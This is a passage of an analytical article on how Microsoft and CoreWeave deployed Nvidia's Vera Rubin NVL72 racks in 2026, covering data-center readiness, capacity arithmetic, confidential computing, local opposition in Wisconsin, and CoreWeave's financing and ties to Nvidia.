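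On memory and packaging, Borkar named the closely stacked memory beside each GPU, which tolerates less variation in temperature, the new removable memory modules for the CPU, and the larger GPU package with its several pieces of silicon. She wrote that Microsoft had "pre-tuned" its supply chain, mechanical design and software for such packages and had tested "similar" memory arrangements. This is the weakest part of the argument, because Nvidia and its suppliers solve most of these problems before the rack leaves the factory, and Blackwell GPUs already contained two pieces of silicon. The memory and the package affect the building mainly through the heat they give off.

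Weight also matters in a two-storey building, though Borkar didn't mention it. A loaded Rubin rack weighs about 1.8 tonnes and is fragile in transport, according to ServerNews' *Фото дня* (2026), and the floor has to be able to support it.

Rubin's network cards are twice as fast as the connections Microsoft described at Atlanta. Redmondmag reported that Azure already supported them. Borkar said more vaguely that Azure's network was "purpose-built to support large-scale AI workloads", which would have been equally true of the old network. By July, Nvidia counted Microsoft among the first companies to bring in its new Spectrum-6 switches, each of which can handle 64 connections at Rubin's full speed. Microsoft was therefore buying new network equipment for its latest AI systems, so "without rework" can at best apply to the building around it. NVLink, which Borkar also listed, comes inside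 the rack and requires little from the data center.

Microsoft designs its server trays so that technicians can replace a faulty one without much rewiring. This saves a lot of expensive downtime, because one broken part can hold up thousands of others. But every buyer gets most of this benefit from the Vera Rubin rack's own cable-free trays, which Nvidia says are up to 18 times faster to assemble and service than Blackwell's.

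### What stands behind the argument

As evidence, Borkar mostly cited Microsoft's good record with earlier racks. In 2025 Microsoft built the first large production cluster of GB300 racks, with more than 4,600 GPUs, for OpenAI. By March 2026 it said it had installed hundreds of thousands of liquid-cooled Blackwell GPUs in under a year.

Some of the evidence is public. In late 2025 Microsoft contributed hardware standards for power, cooling and networking to industry forums (Microsoft, *Accelerating open-source infrastructure development for frontier AI at scale*). In a recent round of MLPerf, a public benchmark for AI hardware, Azure trained a model on 10,240 Blackwell GPUs, the largest entry in the round (Salvator, 2026, *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs*). That is good evidence that Microsoft can make about 140 racks work together, but it doesn't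 show whether a row at Fairwater can feed ten racks at 200 kilowatts.

The best support is that by July, six months after Borkar's post, Nvidia listed Azure among the clouds with Vera Rubin racks running. Microsoft could hardly have had racks running that soon if every one of its buildings had needed major reconstruction first. Nvidia's listing doesn't show which buildings took the racks.

### Which sites did the companies mean?

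Nvidia mentioned only "future" Fairwater sites, while Borkar included the existing two. The statements may not conflict, because Nvidia described where Microsoft would put the racks and Borkar described where it could. The Wisconsin site also loosely counts as both existing and future, since Microsoft had nearly finished building it in January but hadn't yet opened it.

Nvidia's version seems the likelier plan for large numbers of racks. Microsoft had designed both existing sites around Blackwell and was still filling them with it. Few companies would remove racks that new, so Rubin would have to go into unused space there or into the other Fairwater sites under construction. The second Wisconsin data center won't be finished until 2028, which is late for a chip launched in January 2026.

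Later statements haven't settled it. In March, Microsoft (2026) wrote that the racks would go into its "modern, liquid-cooled Azure datacenters" over the following months, without naming one. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft First to Power On NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 GPUs* (2026) described this as a rollout at Fairwater in Wisconsin and Atlanta. That may be based on better information, or it may combine the March announcement with Borkar's post. In June, ServerNews, a Russian trade site, reported in a headline that the Wisconsin data center was already prepared for Vera Rubin, which doesn't mean it had any. Satya Nadella's photographs of a delivery in August did not identify the data center, and in November Salvator wrote only that the systems were running "in Azure data centers".

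That phrase covers a lot of places. Microsoft also liquid-cools AI racks in many older data centers, with heat exchangers that don't need a building-wide water supply. In July Nvidia announced that Rubin would also power Microsoft's AI infrastructure in Europe, as part of a partnership with the French developer Mistral that draws on tens of thousands of GPUs. Public information through November supports Borkar's claim that Azure could take the racks, but it doesn't show that any went to Wisconsin or Atlanta. Microsoft built the Fairwater sites for this kind of machine, so I think at least some went to one of them, but that is an inference.

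### Objections in Wisconsin

Neighbours of the Wisconsin site have complained mostly about disturbance. On 1 July 2026, about a week after Microsoft announced that the data center was fully operational, residents of Mount Pleasant and nearby Sturtevant filed a class action over noise, light, dust and heavy trucks (Lee, 2026, *Microsoft AI data center faces Wisconsin lawsuit over noise and light pollution*). The dust and trucks should ease when construction ends, but that could take a decade because more buildings are planned. The noise may last longer, because cooling without evaporation saves water but needs many fans.

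People in the region had earlier worried about water use. Microsoft replied in *Made in Wisconsin* that the data center would need about as much water in a year as a typical restaurant, or as a golf course uses in a week in peak summer. At Atlanta, filling the cooling loop took as much water as 20 homes use in a year, and Microsoft expects that water to last at least six years. These amounts are small for buildings of this size, but they exclude any water that power stations use to generate the sites' electricity.

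Electricity is the larger demand. Microsoft says it is paying in advance for the power and grid equipment it will use, so that its demand doesn't raise other customers' bills. It has also promised to match every kilowatt-hour it takes from fossil fuels with carbon-free energy, partly from a new 250-megawatt solar project in Portage County. A solar farm that far north averages perhaps a fifth of its rated output over the year, which would be 50 megawatts for this project. If the first data center ran at its full 337.6 megawatts, the project would cover around 15 percent of its consumption, so Microsoft will need several other sources to keep the promise.

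Unlike the plaintiffs, the village government has supported Microsoft's expansion. In January its board approved site plans for up to 15 more data centers over the next decade. In October Microsoft asked to amend a plan for nine of them, cutting the number to seven but raising the floor space from 5.2 to 5.8 million square feet. *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant* (Casey, 2026) reports that the planning commission agreed unanimously but set more than a dozen conditions, including that Microsoft look into noise protection for part of the site. A Microsoft spokesperson said the changes "in no way reflect a reduction in our ambition" and would speed up construction.

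In September Microsoft also gave up a development incentive worth $5 million a year, and the money will go towards lower property taxes in Mount Pleasant, FOX6 News Milwaukee's *Mount Pleasant data center* (2026) reported. Microsoft plans another data center on about 240 acres in Kenosha, eight miles away. Neither that project nor the seven buildings is likely to open in time for the first Rubin racks, so local opposition to them would mostly delay the installation of later chips.

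## How many chips is "hundreds of thousands", and how far has Microsoft got?

Nvidia's figure for Microsoft is "hundreds of thousands" of Superchips, which read literally means at least 200,000. Each Superchip carries two GPUs and each rack holds 36 Superchips, so 200,000 Superchips would amount to 400,000 GPUs in about 5,560 racks.

Supermicro's building plan uses a figure of 200 kilowatts per rack. At that rate, 180 Superchips need 1 megawatt, so 200,000 would draw about 1.1 gigawatts before cooling. Nvidia's own planning figure of 40,000 GPUs per 100 megawatts gives a similar total of 1 gigawatt.

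### Would they fit at Fairwater?

The only published capacity for a Fairwater site is 337.6 megawatts, for the first Wisconsin data center. If all of that power went to Rubin racks and none to cooling, the data center could run about 1,690 racks, or 61,000 Superchips. Microsoft would need more than three such data centers to reach 200,000. The second one in Wisconsin, due in 2028, would bring the total to roughly 122,000 if it gets the same amount of power.

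Mujtaba, in *Microsoft's Fairwater AI Datacenter Goes Live Early*, reported that the first data center was opening with hundreds of thousands of Blackwell GPUs. In November 2025, Nvidia had described the whole Fairwater superfactory as powered by Blackwell.

The first Wisconsin data center has power for only about 174,000 Blackwell GPUs, so "hundreds of thousands" may sometimes mean little more than "over 100,000". If Nvidia confused Superchips with single GPUs, as Microsoft's January post did, all the totals would be half as large.

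| Reading of "hundreds of thousands of Superchips" | Superchips | GPUs | Racks | Power at 200 kW per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 100,000, and "Superchip" means one GPU | 50,000 | 100,000 | 1,389 | 278 MW |
| Just over 100,000 Superchips | 100,000 | 200,000 | 2,778 | 556 MW |
| Lowest literal reading | 200,000 | 400,000 | 5,556 | 1,111 MW |
| Highest literal reading | 900,000 | 1,800,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 MW |

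One data center like the first in Wisconsin could power the smallest of these installations, while the largest would need about fifteen. The literal 200,000 is still the most sensible starting point, because Nvidia designed the Superchip and presumably gave the right number of GPUs for it, and the known mistake was Microsoft's.

### How long would it take?

Nvidia did not say when Microsoft will reach hundreds of thousands of chips, but a rough estimate is possible because Microsoft deployed hundreds of thousands of Blackwell GPUs in under a year. If that means 200,000 to 400,000 a year, 400,000 Rubin GPUs would take one to two years. Microsoft's first production systems arrived in August 2026, so it would reach that number between August 2027 and August 2028. It could take longer because each Rubin rack needs over 40 percent more power than a Blackwell rack, or less time if Microsoft opens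 several new sites at once.

Limited supply also makes it unlikely that Microsoft will finish quickly. King of Computer Media's *Microsoft and NVIDIA officially announce* (2026) cites unnamed supply-chain sources who expected shipments of 250,000 to 300,000 Rubin GPUs to all customers in the last quarter of 2026. The estimate is weakly sourced, but at that rate Microsoft would need every Rubin GPU shipped for four to five months to get 400,000.

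Nvidia's sales forecast supports the same conclusion. In August, the company expected to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in its third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. That would cover 5,560 racks only if each cost $3.6 million or less and Microsoft was the only buyer. So Microsoft almost certainly had well under 200,000 Superchips at the start of December.

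### From a lab in March to data centers in August

On Friday, 13 March, Satya Nadella wrote on X that Microsoft was the first cloud to bring up an NVL72 for validation, according to a copy of the post on Circlo, a small technology site. Converge Digest reported two days later that the system was inside Microsoft's cloud infrastructure, which makes it sound as if customers might soon use it.

In its own announcement on 16 March, Microsoft claimed only to be the first *hyperscale* cloud to power on an NVL72. It said it had done so "in our labs", where a test rack adds no capacity to the cloud.

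The word "hyperscale" limits the comparison to a few very large companies. Microsoft dropped it in November and went back to "first cloud". CoreWeave's later claim to be the first AI cloud to bring up *and validate* a rack doesn't necessarily conflict with either version, because Microsoft had announced the start of its tests and CoreWeave had announced the end of its own.

In the same March post, Microsoft announced initial support for Vera Rubin on Azure Local, its software for running Azure services on a customer's own premises. This could matter to governments that won't put their data in a public cloud. But the announcement is about software compatibility, and the customer would still have to obtain the hardware.

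Microsoft also promised to put the racks into its data centers "over the next few months", and it took five months. On 22 July, Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*, reported Nvidia's statement that racks were already running at Azure, CoreWeave, Google Cloud and Oracle. But Microsoft dates its first production systems to August.

The July racks were most likely test systems. Nvidia wrote that they were running "at partners", which could describe a rack in Microsoft's lab. Some may also have been in a data center already, while engineers prepared them for paid work. Either way, the July list is poor evidence that Azure customers could use them.

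In August, Nadella posted the first photographs of workers delivering and unpacking NVL72 racks at a Microsoft data center. ServerNews republished them on 24 August. In a post on X on 21 August, quoted by King of Computer Media, Nvidia congratulated Microsoft's teams and wrote that Vera Rubin was "ramping into full production".

Microsoft has a strong claim to being the first large cloud company to switch on a Vera Rubin rack, but a much weaker claim to having the first rack used by an outside customer. Nvidia says Ineffable Intelligence was running software on a Google Cloud instance with Rubin GPUs in July. King of Computer Media concluded that Microsoft was the first cloud provider in the world to deploy Vera Rubin in large data centers, but Nvidia did not claim that when it congratulated Microsoft, and Google is an obvious counterexample.

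Microsoft (2026) confirmed the August milestone in *Join NVIDIA and Microsoft at Ignite 2026*, a short guide to its annual conference published on 12 November, writing that it had "delivered the first production Vera Rubin systems in our datacenters". "First" probably means Microsoft's first, since Nvidia was shipping to several companies that summer. The plural "systems" means at least two racks. The cluster of GB300 racks that Microsoft presented in 2025 as the first large one of its generation had about 64. The lowest literal reading of Nvidia's January figure would require nearly 90 clusters of that size.

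### The preview in November

Some customers could use the new machines by the time of the San Francisco conference, which ran from 17 to 20 November. On 19 November, Salvator wrote for Nvidia that the two companies were "expanding access" to a preview of Azure virtual machines running on NVL72 systems. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, which a cloud company runs on its own hardware and rents out. "Expanding" implies that a first group of customers already had access, but Salvator named none.

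This mostly meets Nvidia's January expectation that Microsoft would deploy Vera Rubin instances in 2026, since virtual machines that selected customers can use are instances by any normal definition. It would fall short if "deploy" meant putting them on open sale.

Microsoft announced a second, more specialised preview on 17 November. Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale* (2026) describes a way to run AI models on Vera Rubin so that the cloud company cannot read the data or copy the model. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a processor normally has to decrypt the data before working on it, so someone who controls the machine could read it from memory. With *confidential computing*, the hardware protects the contents of memory while a program runs, even from the operator.

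The customer also needs evidence that the protection is on. The chips provide it through *attestation*, producing signed measurements of the firmware and software they are running. The customer compares these with known good values and releases the keys to its data only if they match.

A large model complicates this because it runs across many GPUs, so the connections between them need encryption as well as each GPU's memory needing protection. Nvidia describes the NVL72 as one protected domain that includes all 72 GPUs, all 36 CPUs and the NVLink connections. Microsoft's design builds on that by giving the customer a "bare metal" instance, a physical machine without a layer of Microsoft's software underneath the customer's operating system. This puts Microsoft outside the boundary of trust. It also gives the customer more responsibility, since a flaw in its own operating system could expose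 everything inside that boundary.

Microsoft designed its conference demonstration around one node with four Rubin GPUs, presumably a single tray of the rack. The planned sequence starts by collecting signed measurements from the platform, the customer's operating system and each GPU. A small program then checks the signatures and confirms that all four GPUs are in confidential mode. Finally, the node loads a 397-billion-parameter model, splits it across the GPUs and answers a request.

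That tests whether the chain of evidence works on real Rubin hardware, but only on an eighteenth of a rack. Four GPUs have 1,152 GB of memory between them, and the model would take up about 794 GB even at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits without using the other 68. It is harder to keep the protection intact at an acceptable speed when a model and its traffic spread over the whole rack. Salvator said the companies were still working on extending the protection to complete racks. Microsoft called the preview a first step toward future products, despite the phrase "at rack scale" in its title.

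### The missing numbers

As of 5 December 2026, Microsoft had apparently not announced when Vera Rubin would be generally available on Azure. AWS had opened its service four days earlier, even though Microsoft had a head start in the lab, where it switched on its first rack in March.

In *Ignite 2026*, Kishan (2026), who runs Azure's computing business, wrote that Microsoft's own general-purpose processor, Cobalt 200, was generally available in 14 regions and would reach 23 by the end of the year. He also named five companies already using it. By contrast, there is no public list of regions or customers for Vera Rubin. The same post introduced Maia 300, Microsoft's newest AI chip, which Kishan forecast would deliver 40 percent more output per watt than leading GPU systems. Nvidia's racks are therefore also competing with an in-house product for attention and perhaps for space.

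No count of installed systems is public either. Microsoft and Nvidia have used the plural since August, which could mean anything from two racks to more than a thousand. Companies usually publish impressive totals, as Microsoft did with Blackwell in March, so Microsoft's silence suggests the number was still fairly small in November. That is only a guess, because Microsoft may also be hiding its capacity from competitors or saving the figure for a later announcement.

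Neither company has confirmed that the August systems are at a Fairwater site, so as far as is publicly known, the number of Superchips at Fairwater could still be zero. Nvidia's January figure of hundreds of thousands was specifically for Fairwater, and Vera Rubin racks in other Azure data centers don't count toward it.

### Who gets the racks first?

Microsoft can rent the GPUs in each new rack to the public, reserve them for a large customer under contract, or use them to run its own products, such as its Copilot assistants. When there are too few GPUs, how Microsoft divides them among these uses determines how long an ordinary Azure customer has to wait.

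Capacity was already short in 2025, and demand has kept rising since. Bishop (2026) reported that Azure revenue grew 48% to $33.2 billion in the quarter to September. Microsoft's capital spending that quarter was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion. Late hardware could explain the shortfall, but so could slower construction or the timing of a few large payments, so it is weak evidence about Rubin.

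The previous generation is a better guide to which customers get new hardware first. Microsoft built that first large GB300 cluster for OpenAI's workloads. Starting with a single big customer is attractive because it can fill a whole cluster with one job, has engineers who can cope with faults, and doesn't need the billing, documentation and support that a public service requires.

Something similar may have happened with Rubin. The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production* reports that Nvidia's Ian Buck told reporters systems were shipping to customers including OpenAI and Azure, and that OpenAI planned to adopt the platform at scale in the third quarter. If those machines were Microsoft's, OpenAI was using Rubin in volume on Azure while most other customers were waiting for a preview. But OpenAI also rents from CoreWeave and may have received the systems through another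 supplier, so this is only a plausible guess. Microsoft has not said how it divides its Rubin capacity.

The agreement with Mistral, which the companies announced in July, may take less of Microsoft's chip supply than its size suggests. Nvidia mentioned "thousands" of Rubin GPUs in connection with Mistral's capacity, and "tens of thousands" for Mistral's cloud and Microsoft's European infrastructure together. It described the agreement as a multibillion-dollar deal to expand AI infrastructure in Europe, where governments and regulated industries want to run models under local law. Mistral's models also became available in Copilot Studio and in Foundry, Microsoft's service for building AI applications.

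Nvidia's account does not make clear who supplies whom. Nvidia wrote that Mistral "is adding its GPU capacity", which suggests that Mistral will operate the thousands of GPUs and that Microsoft may rent some of them. That would give Microsoft more capacity and could shorten the wait for its customers. If Microsoft is instead going to host the GPUs for Mistral, it would have less capacity to offer others. Nvidia's phrase "shared platform" fits both arrangements.

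The quantities are small compared with the January figure. "Thousands" could reasonably mean up to 10,000 GPUs, which would fill about 140 racks. "Tens of thousands" literally means at least 20,000, which would fill 278 racks and draw about 56 megawatts. Those 20,000 GPUs are 5 percent of the 400,000 in the lowest literal reading of Microsoft's plan. Microsoft could easily absorb such a commitment over several years.

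The European commitment would take a much larger share of Microsoft's supply in the first months. If Microsoft received a fifth of the 250,000 GPUs that the supply-chain sources expected in the last quarter of 2026, it would have 50,000, and a commitment of 20,000 would take 40 percent of them. Nvidia gave no delivery schedule for the European systems, so they may arrive well after that. They also wouldn't count toward Microsoft's total for Fairwater, because all the announced Fairwater sites are in the United States.

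## What did being "among the first" bring CoreWeave?

CoreWeave had an outside customer using Vera Rubin more than two months before Microsoft widened its preview in November 2026. CoreWeave is far smaller than Microsoft, and its business is almost entirely renting out Nvidia GPUs, along with the networks, storage and software needed to use them. It started in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner and later began serving AI developers. Its shares have traded on Nasdaq since March 2025.

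A few very large customers have always provided most of CoreWeave's business. Microsoft, which was also on Nvidia's January list, alone accounted for 62 percent of revenue in 2024, according to the prospectus for CoreWeave's share listing. In 2025 OpenAI signed contracts worth up to $22.4 billion and Meta signed one worth up to $14.2 billion. CIO Dive also named IBM as a customer.

### How CoreWeave pays for its chips

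CoreWeave has to buy GPUs years before it earns back their price in rent, and it borrows most of the difference. In a typical deal, a customer signs up for several years and agrees to pay whether or not it uses the machines. CoreWeave puts the contract and the equipment into a subsidiary, which borrows against both. The customer's payments go to the lenders first, and CoreWeave keeps what is left.

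Many of these are delayed-draw loans, which the borrower takes in stages as equipment arrives. CoreWeave closed one for $3.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The Energy Mag describes it as the first loan of its kind that banks had offered to a wide group of lenders.

The lenders depend more on the customer's credit than on CoreWeave's, so the rates can be reasonable. CoreWeave also sells unsecured bonds, whose holders have no claim on particular GPUs or contracts. Investors want much higher returns on these bonds, some of which yielded over 16 percent in November, according to Wheatley (2026) in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*. A new loan tied to customer contracts was expected to cost 7 to 7.5 percent.

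Delays are the main weakness of this model. Interest is due once CoreWeave has drawn the money, but the customer starts paying only when the GPUs work. In November 2025, a developer building one of its data centers fell behind, and CoreWeave cut its planned capital spending for that year to between $12 billion and $14 billion (Fortune, 2025). CoreWeave therefore has good reason to learn how to install a new kind of rack quickly.

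### What Mission Control does

In the summary at the top of its January release, Nvidia (2026) wrote that CoreWeave's Rubin systems would be "operated through CoreWeave Mission Control". This is the software CoreWeave uses to test its machines, watch them and take faulty ones out of service. (Nvidia sells a management program of its own under the same name.)

Nvidia didn't explain why it mentioned a customer's software in a chip launch. The most likely reason is that all the cloud providers were getting nearly the same rack, so CoreWeave needed something else to set it apart. The mention also gave free advertising to a company in which Nvidia already held shares.

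Mission Control manages nodes, meaning individual servers. In an NVL72, a node is presumably one tray. According to *ClusterMAX 2.0*, SemiAnalysis' rating of AI clouds, CoreWeave registers a node in Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software across many machines, before the node is online. The system can then compare what should be in the rack with what is actually there.

The health checks come next. An engineer interviewed in CoreWeave's *Ask an Engineer* says they include running the GPUs at full load, testing the communication between them, and giving them various training tasks. The training tasks are useful because a GPU can pass a simple test and still slow down or fail under the mixed load of a real job.

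The checks continue after a customer starts using the system. The Node Lifecycle Controller replaces a node when its readings cross a set threshold, and the Fleet Lifecycle Controller checks machines for slower deterioration over their lives. CoreWeave's *What Comes Next* reports more than 200 million readings per second across all its customers' systems.

CoreWeave goes to this trouble because one failed node sends a whole training job back to its last saved copy. If a job on 30,000 GPUs saves its work every hour, a failure destroys on average half an hour's work on each GPU, or 15,000 GPU-hours in total, and restarting takes more time. Replacing the node is also slower than in an ordinary cloud. CoreWeave's customers often get the whole physical machine, and SemiAnalysis points out that changing its operating system takes longer than starting a new virtual machine.

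For Vera Rubin, CoreWeave added two pieces of hardware called Racky and Valvey. Racky sits at the top of the rack and collects readings on power, temperature and leaks. Valvey is a set of valves that the Mission Control software can open and close. Several racks often share one coolant pump unit, and in a simpler system a technician might have to interrupt the flow to all of them to repair one. CoreWeave wrote in a technical post in June that Valvey lets the software shut off a single leaking rack while its neighbours keep running.

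CoreWeave says that with Mission Control, up to 96 percent of computing time in training goes to useful work. That figure is a best case, and it describes CoreWeave's cloud in general, not Rubin. SemiAnalysis has twice given CoreWeave its highest rating, which is better evidence because it comes from outside the company, but both ratings predate the new racks. CoreWeave doesn't charge extra for Mission Control, so any revenue from it would have to come from higher rents or from keeping customers who might otherwise have left.

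### From one rack to a paying customer

On 1 June 2026, CoreWeave (2026) announced that it had brought up and validated a Vera Rubin NVL72 with servers from Dell. This was probably a single rack, since Dell's chief executive, Michael Dell, referred in the release to "the first NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 rack", and Nvidia was telling customers at about that time that production shipments would begin in the fall. In July CoreWeave wrote that the milestone had shown the platform "running at production scale", which is an overstatement if only one rack was running.

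The June announcements give more detail about the network. CoreWeave gives each Rubin GPU 1.6 terabits per second to the rest of the cluster and says its Ethernet design can join more than 120,000 GPUs. It didn't publish the calculation, but the number is easy to reconstruct from Nvidia's Spectrum-6 switch, which can serve 512 connections of 200 gigabits each. A two-layer network of these switches can join 512 × 256, or 131,072, GPUs at full speed. Each GPU needs eight connections, so CoreWeave would build eight of these networks side by side. Microsoft may well use a similar method at Fairwater.

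Nobody could yet rent a Rubin GPU from CoreWeave. Its June post invited interested companies to fill out a form and request a briefing on capacity and timing. The post named only one future user, the trading firm Jane Street, whose head of quantitative research praised CoreWeave's reliability on earlier chips. Jane Street had agreed that spring to invest $1 billion in CoreWeave, so it had a financial interest in praising the company.

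On 21 July CoreWeave and Nvidia published the first measurements from a working Vera Rubin system, comparing its output per megawatt with Blackwell's. Nvidia still referred to customers' use of the system in the future tense that day, writing that AI labs and businesses "will use" Vera Rubin on CoreWeave's cloud.

The first of them was Cognition, the startup behind Devin, an AI agent that writes software. Patrizio reported that Cognition had a Vera Rubin cluster running in early September and ran its own performance tests on it. CoreWeave announced this around 1 October at its conference in San Francisco. Nvidia had promised Rubin on CoreWeave from the second half of 2026, and CoreWeave met that schedule almost four months before the end of the year. Google's cloud already had an outside user on Rubin in July.

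### Was it on general sale?

The term probably didn't mean here what AWS meant by it two months later. Patrizio named only one customer and reported that existing customers "will be able to" run Rubin with the tools they already used for Blackwell, which suggests that most of them weren't running it yet.

Scarcity is a stronger reason for doubt. In August Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, spoke of sold-out capacity and said its prices for Blackwell and Vera Rubin were "setting new highs", according to Fortune (2026). That was about a month before Cognition's cluster started, so CoreWeave must have been agreeing Rubin prices in advance. Much of the hardware that arrived in the autumn would have gone to customers who had already signed. A new customer could ask for a quote in October but might have had to wait a long time for a machine.

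The label matters less for CoreWeave than for Amazon. A small company can rent one computer for an afternoon from AWS's public catalogue. CoreWeave makes most of its money from contracts that run for years and fill whole data halls, and those customers care most about the date in their own contract. The October offer is best described as a production service with at least one customer and undisclosed terms of access. Cognition's "cluster" could have been any size from two racks to two hundred.

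### Two claims to be first

On 1 June, CoreWeave claimed to be the first "AI cloud" to bring up and validate an NVL72. That claim and Microsoft's from March could both be true because the "AI cloud" category excludes Microsoft.

Later in June, CoreWeave broadened its claim by dropping the word "AI", calling itself "the first cloud provider" to bring up and validate an NVL72. This version also covers Microsoft, so it can be true only if Microsoft took more than eleven weeks to finish testing a rack that was running by mid-March. That is possible, since early hardware often needs many repairs and software updates, but Microsoft did not announce when it finished, so outsiders can't check. Nvidia, which supplied both companies and knew the dates, kept the narrower "first AI cloud" when it repeated the claim in July.

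Mujtaba's *The World's Top Cloud Providers Are Now Getting NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72* reported that CoreWeave and Oracle had received the world's first systems for validation, although Microsoft had received one months earlier.

These titles have some marketing value but are of very little use to a customer. A single validated rack shows that CoreWeave's engineers understand the machine. The gap of about three months between that rack and Cognition's cluster is more useful, because it roughly shows how long the remaining work took, including the wait for more hardware.

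### The November results

On 10 November, CoreWeave reported that its third-quarter revenue had risen 168 percent from a year earlier to $3.66 billion. It also raised its forecast for 2026 to between $13 billion and $13.3 billion (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

Very little of that revenue can have come from Vera Rubin, because the first customer's cluster had been running for less than a month when the quarter ended on 30 September. Older chips were also doing well. Intrator had said in August that they were renting at prices not seen in years.

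Rubin should matter more in the backlog, the value of signed contracts that CoreWeave has not yet fulfilled. The backlog rose from $104 billion to $132.5 billion in three months. Allowing for the revenue recorded in that time, CoreWeave must have added about $32 billion in new business. Some of this is almost certainly for Rubin, because a customer signing in the summer of 2026 for GPUs to be delivered in 2027 would want the current generation. But the total isn't broken down by chip, and CoreWeave will collect it only if it finds the buildings, power and money to deliver.

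In November, CoreWeave expected to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, almost three times its revenue and about three times what it had planned to spend in 2025. Its debt stood at $46.9 billion. Interest for the quarter was $846 million, four times its operating profit of $207 million, and its net loss grew from $110 million to $709 million. One analyst Dina quotes called the company "a structurally challenged business".

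The interest works out to roughly 7 percent a year on the debt at the end of the quarter. Some of CoreWeave's bonds yield 16 percent, so new unsecured borrowing would cost more than twice as much. Nitin Agrawal, the chief financial officer, said the parent company did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at such yields through 2027.

CoreWeave is turning to its customers instead, and expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. A customer that pays early in effect lends CoreWeave the money for the GPUs and runs the risk that they arrive late. Few would agree to that if they could easily find the same machines elsewhere, so the prepayments are good evidence of strong demand. They may also be the clearest benefit CoreWeave got from having new chips early, although customers may have been prepaying for Blackwell too.

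CoreWeave's shares had lost more than 40 percent of their value in the month before the results, Wheatley reported, as the market turned against cloud companies with heavy debts. They rose about 5 percent on the evening of the results. Early access to Rubin had helped CoreWeave find customers, but raising money was still expensive for the company.

### Nvidia as shareholder and customer

Nvidia sells CoreWeave most of its equipment and has supported it financially in at least three ways.

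Nvidia first invested in CoreWeave in 2023. By August 2026 it owned close to 13 percent of the company, according to Fortune. When the companies announced Nvidia's $2 billion investment in January 2026, they also listed early adoption of Rubin, Vera CPUs and BlueField storage among their joint plans. They presented the investment and the adoption as parts of one expanded relationship, though Nvidia did not say that the money was conditional on CoreWeave buying these products.

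Nvidia has also agreed that, through April 2032, it will buy data center capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others. CoreWeave disclosed the order, which has an initial value of $6.3 billion, in a September 2025 filing. Nvidia may pay little or nothing if other customers keep buying the capacity, but if they stop, CoreWeave will still have some income with which to repay its lenders.

Nvidia is also helping to find money for the whole industry. On 10 August it announced a plan with Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield, four of the largest investment firms, to mobilise $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Intrator told analysts in November that most of the capital CoreWeave needs in 2027 would come from customers' prepayments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia. He did not say how much would come from each group. Support from a hardware partner could take many forms, such as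 buying more shares or letting CoreWeave pay its bills later.

Nvidia's stake in CoreWeave may have helped the company get Rubin systems early, since Nvidia gains as both supplier and shareholder when CoreWeave does well. But a cloud company could evidently get early systems by being a big and competent buyer. Microsoft had a rack running before CoreWeave did, without Nvidia owning a large part of it, and Google had an outside user before CoreWeave did.

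### Does Nvidia finance demand for its own chips?

Critics call arrangements like these circular. Nvidia buys CoreWeave shares, CoreWeave uses the money to raise loans and buy Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia records the sale as revenue. This makes Nvidia's results look stronger than they would if every customer had to pay without its help. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, wrote in November 2025 that real final demand was tiny and that dealers were funding almost all customers.

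The usual comparison is with Lucent, a telephone equipment maker that lent heavily to its customers in the late 1990s. When those customers failed, Lucent lost the loans and the sales.

Nvidia rejected the comparison in a memo to analysts that same month. It said it did not rely on financing its customers to increase revenue, that its investments were small relative to its sales, and that the companies it invested in raised most of their money from others. Intrator defended such deals in more general terms at a conference in December 2025, describing them as companies working together to cope with a violent change in supply and demand.

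The sums support Nvidia on the narrow point, because its cash can't explain most of CoreWeave's purchases. Nvidia's January investment of $2 billion would cover less than three weeks of CoreWeave's 2026 spending, and equals about 1 percent of Nvidia's $194 billion in data center revenue for the fiscal year that ended that month. If Nvidia had to pay the full $6.3 billion, spread evenly until 2032, that would come to about $1 billion a year, or 7 percent of CoreWeave's expected 2026 revenue.

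But comparing the totals understates Nvidia's influence, because lenders rarely finance a project without shareholders who will take the first losses. If lenders were willing to provide four dollars for every dollar of shareholders' money, $2 billion from Nvidia would support $10 billion of purchases. Nvidia's guarantee to buy unsold capacity could make them more willing to lend. These effects don't appear in any published figure, because nobody can observe what the lenders would have done without Nvidia.

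The strength of this demand therefore depends largely on where CoreWeave's customers get their money. Microsoft and Meta can pay CoreWeave from the large profits of their other businesses, so a contract with either is real demand, regardless of who helped CoreWeave buy the chips. OpenAI's case is less clear because it spends more than it earns and depends on investors. Nvidia was negotiating a partnership with OpenAI in February 2026. If OpenAI pays CoreWeave with money that came from Nvidia, some of the demand is circular, even though the contract is with an outside customer. A breakdown of the $132.5 billion backlog by customer would show how much of it comes from companies that depend on investors to cover their spending.

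CoreWeave's sold-out capacity and rising prices count against the strongest version of the criticism, that Nvidia created most of the demand. If it had, GPUs should be standing idle, rents should be falling, and Nvidia would be paying for the unsold capacity. Intrator described the opposite in August 2026. He has an interest in saying so, but the prepayments and revenue growth fit his account.

High use during a boom is a weaker defence against the other half of the argument, which is about what happens afterwards. If demand for AI computing fell sharply, CoreWeave would order fewer chips, Nvidia's shares in CoreWeave would lose value, and Nvidia would have to start buying CoreWeave's unsold capacity, all at the same time. If CoreWeave raised more of its 2027 capital from hardware partners, it would depend less on expensive bonds, but Nvidia would be more exposed to these losses.

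## Why did Amazon buy Vera Rubin while building its own chips?

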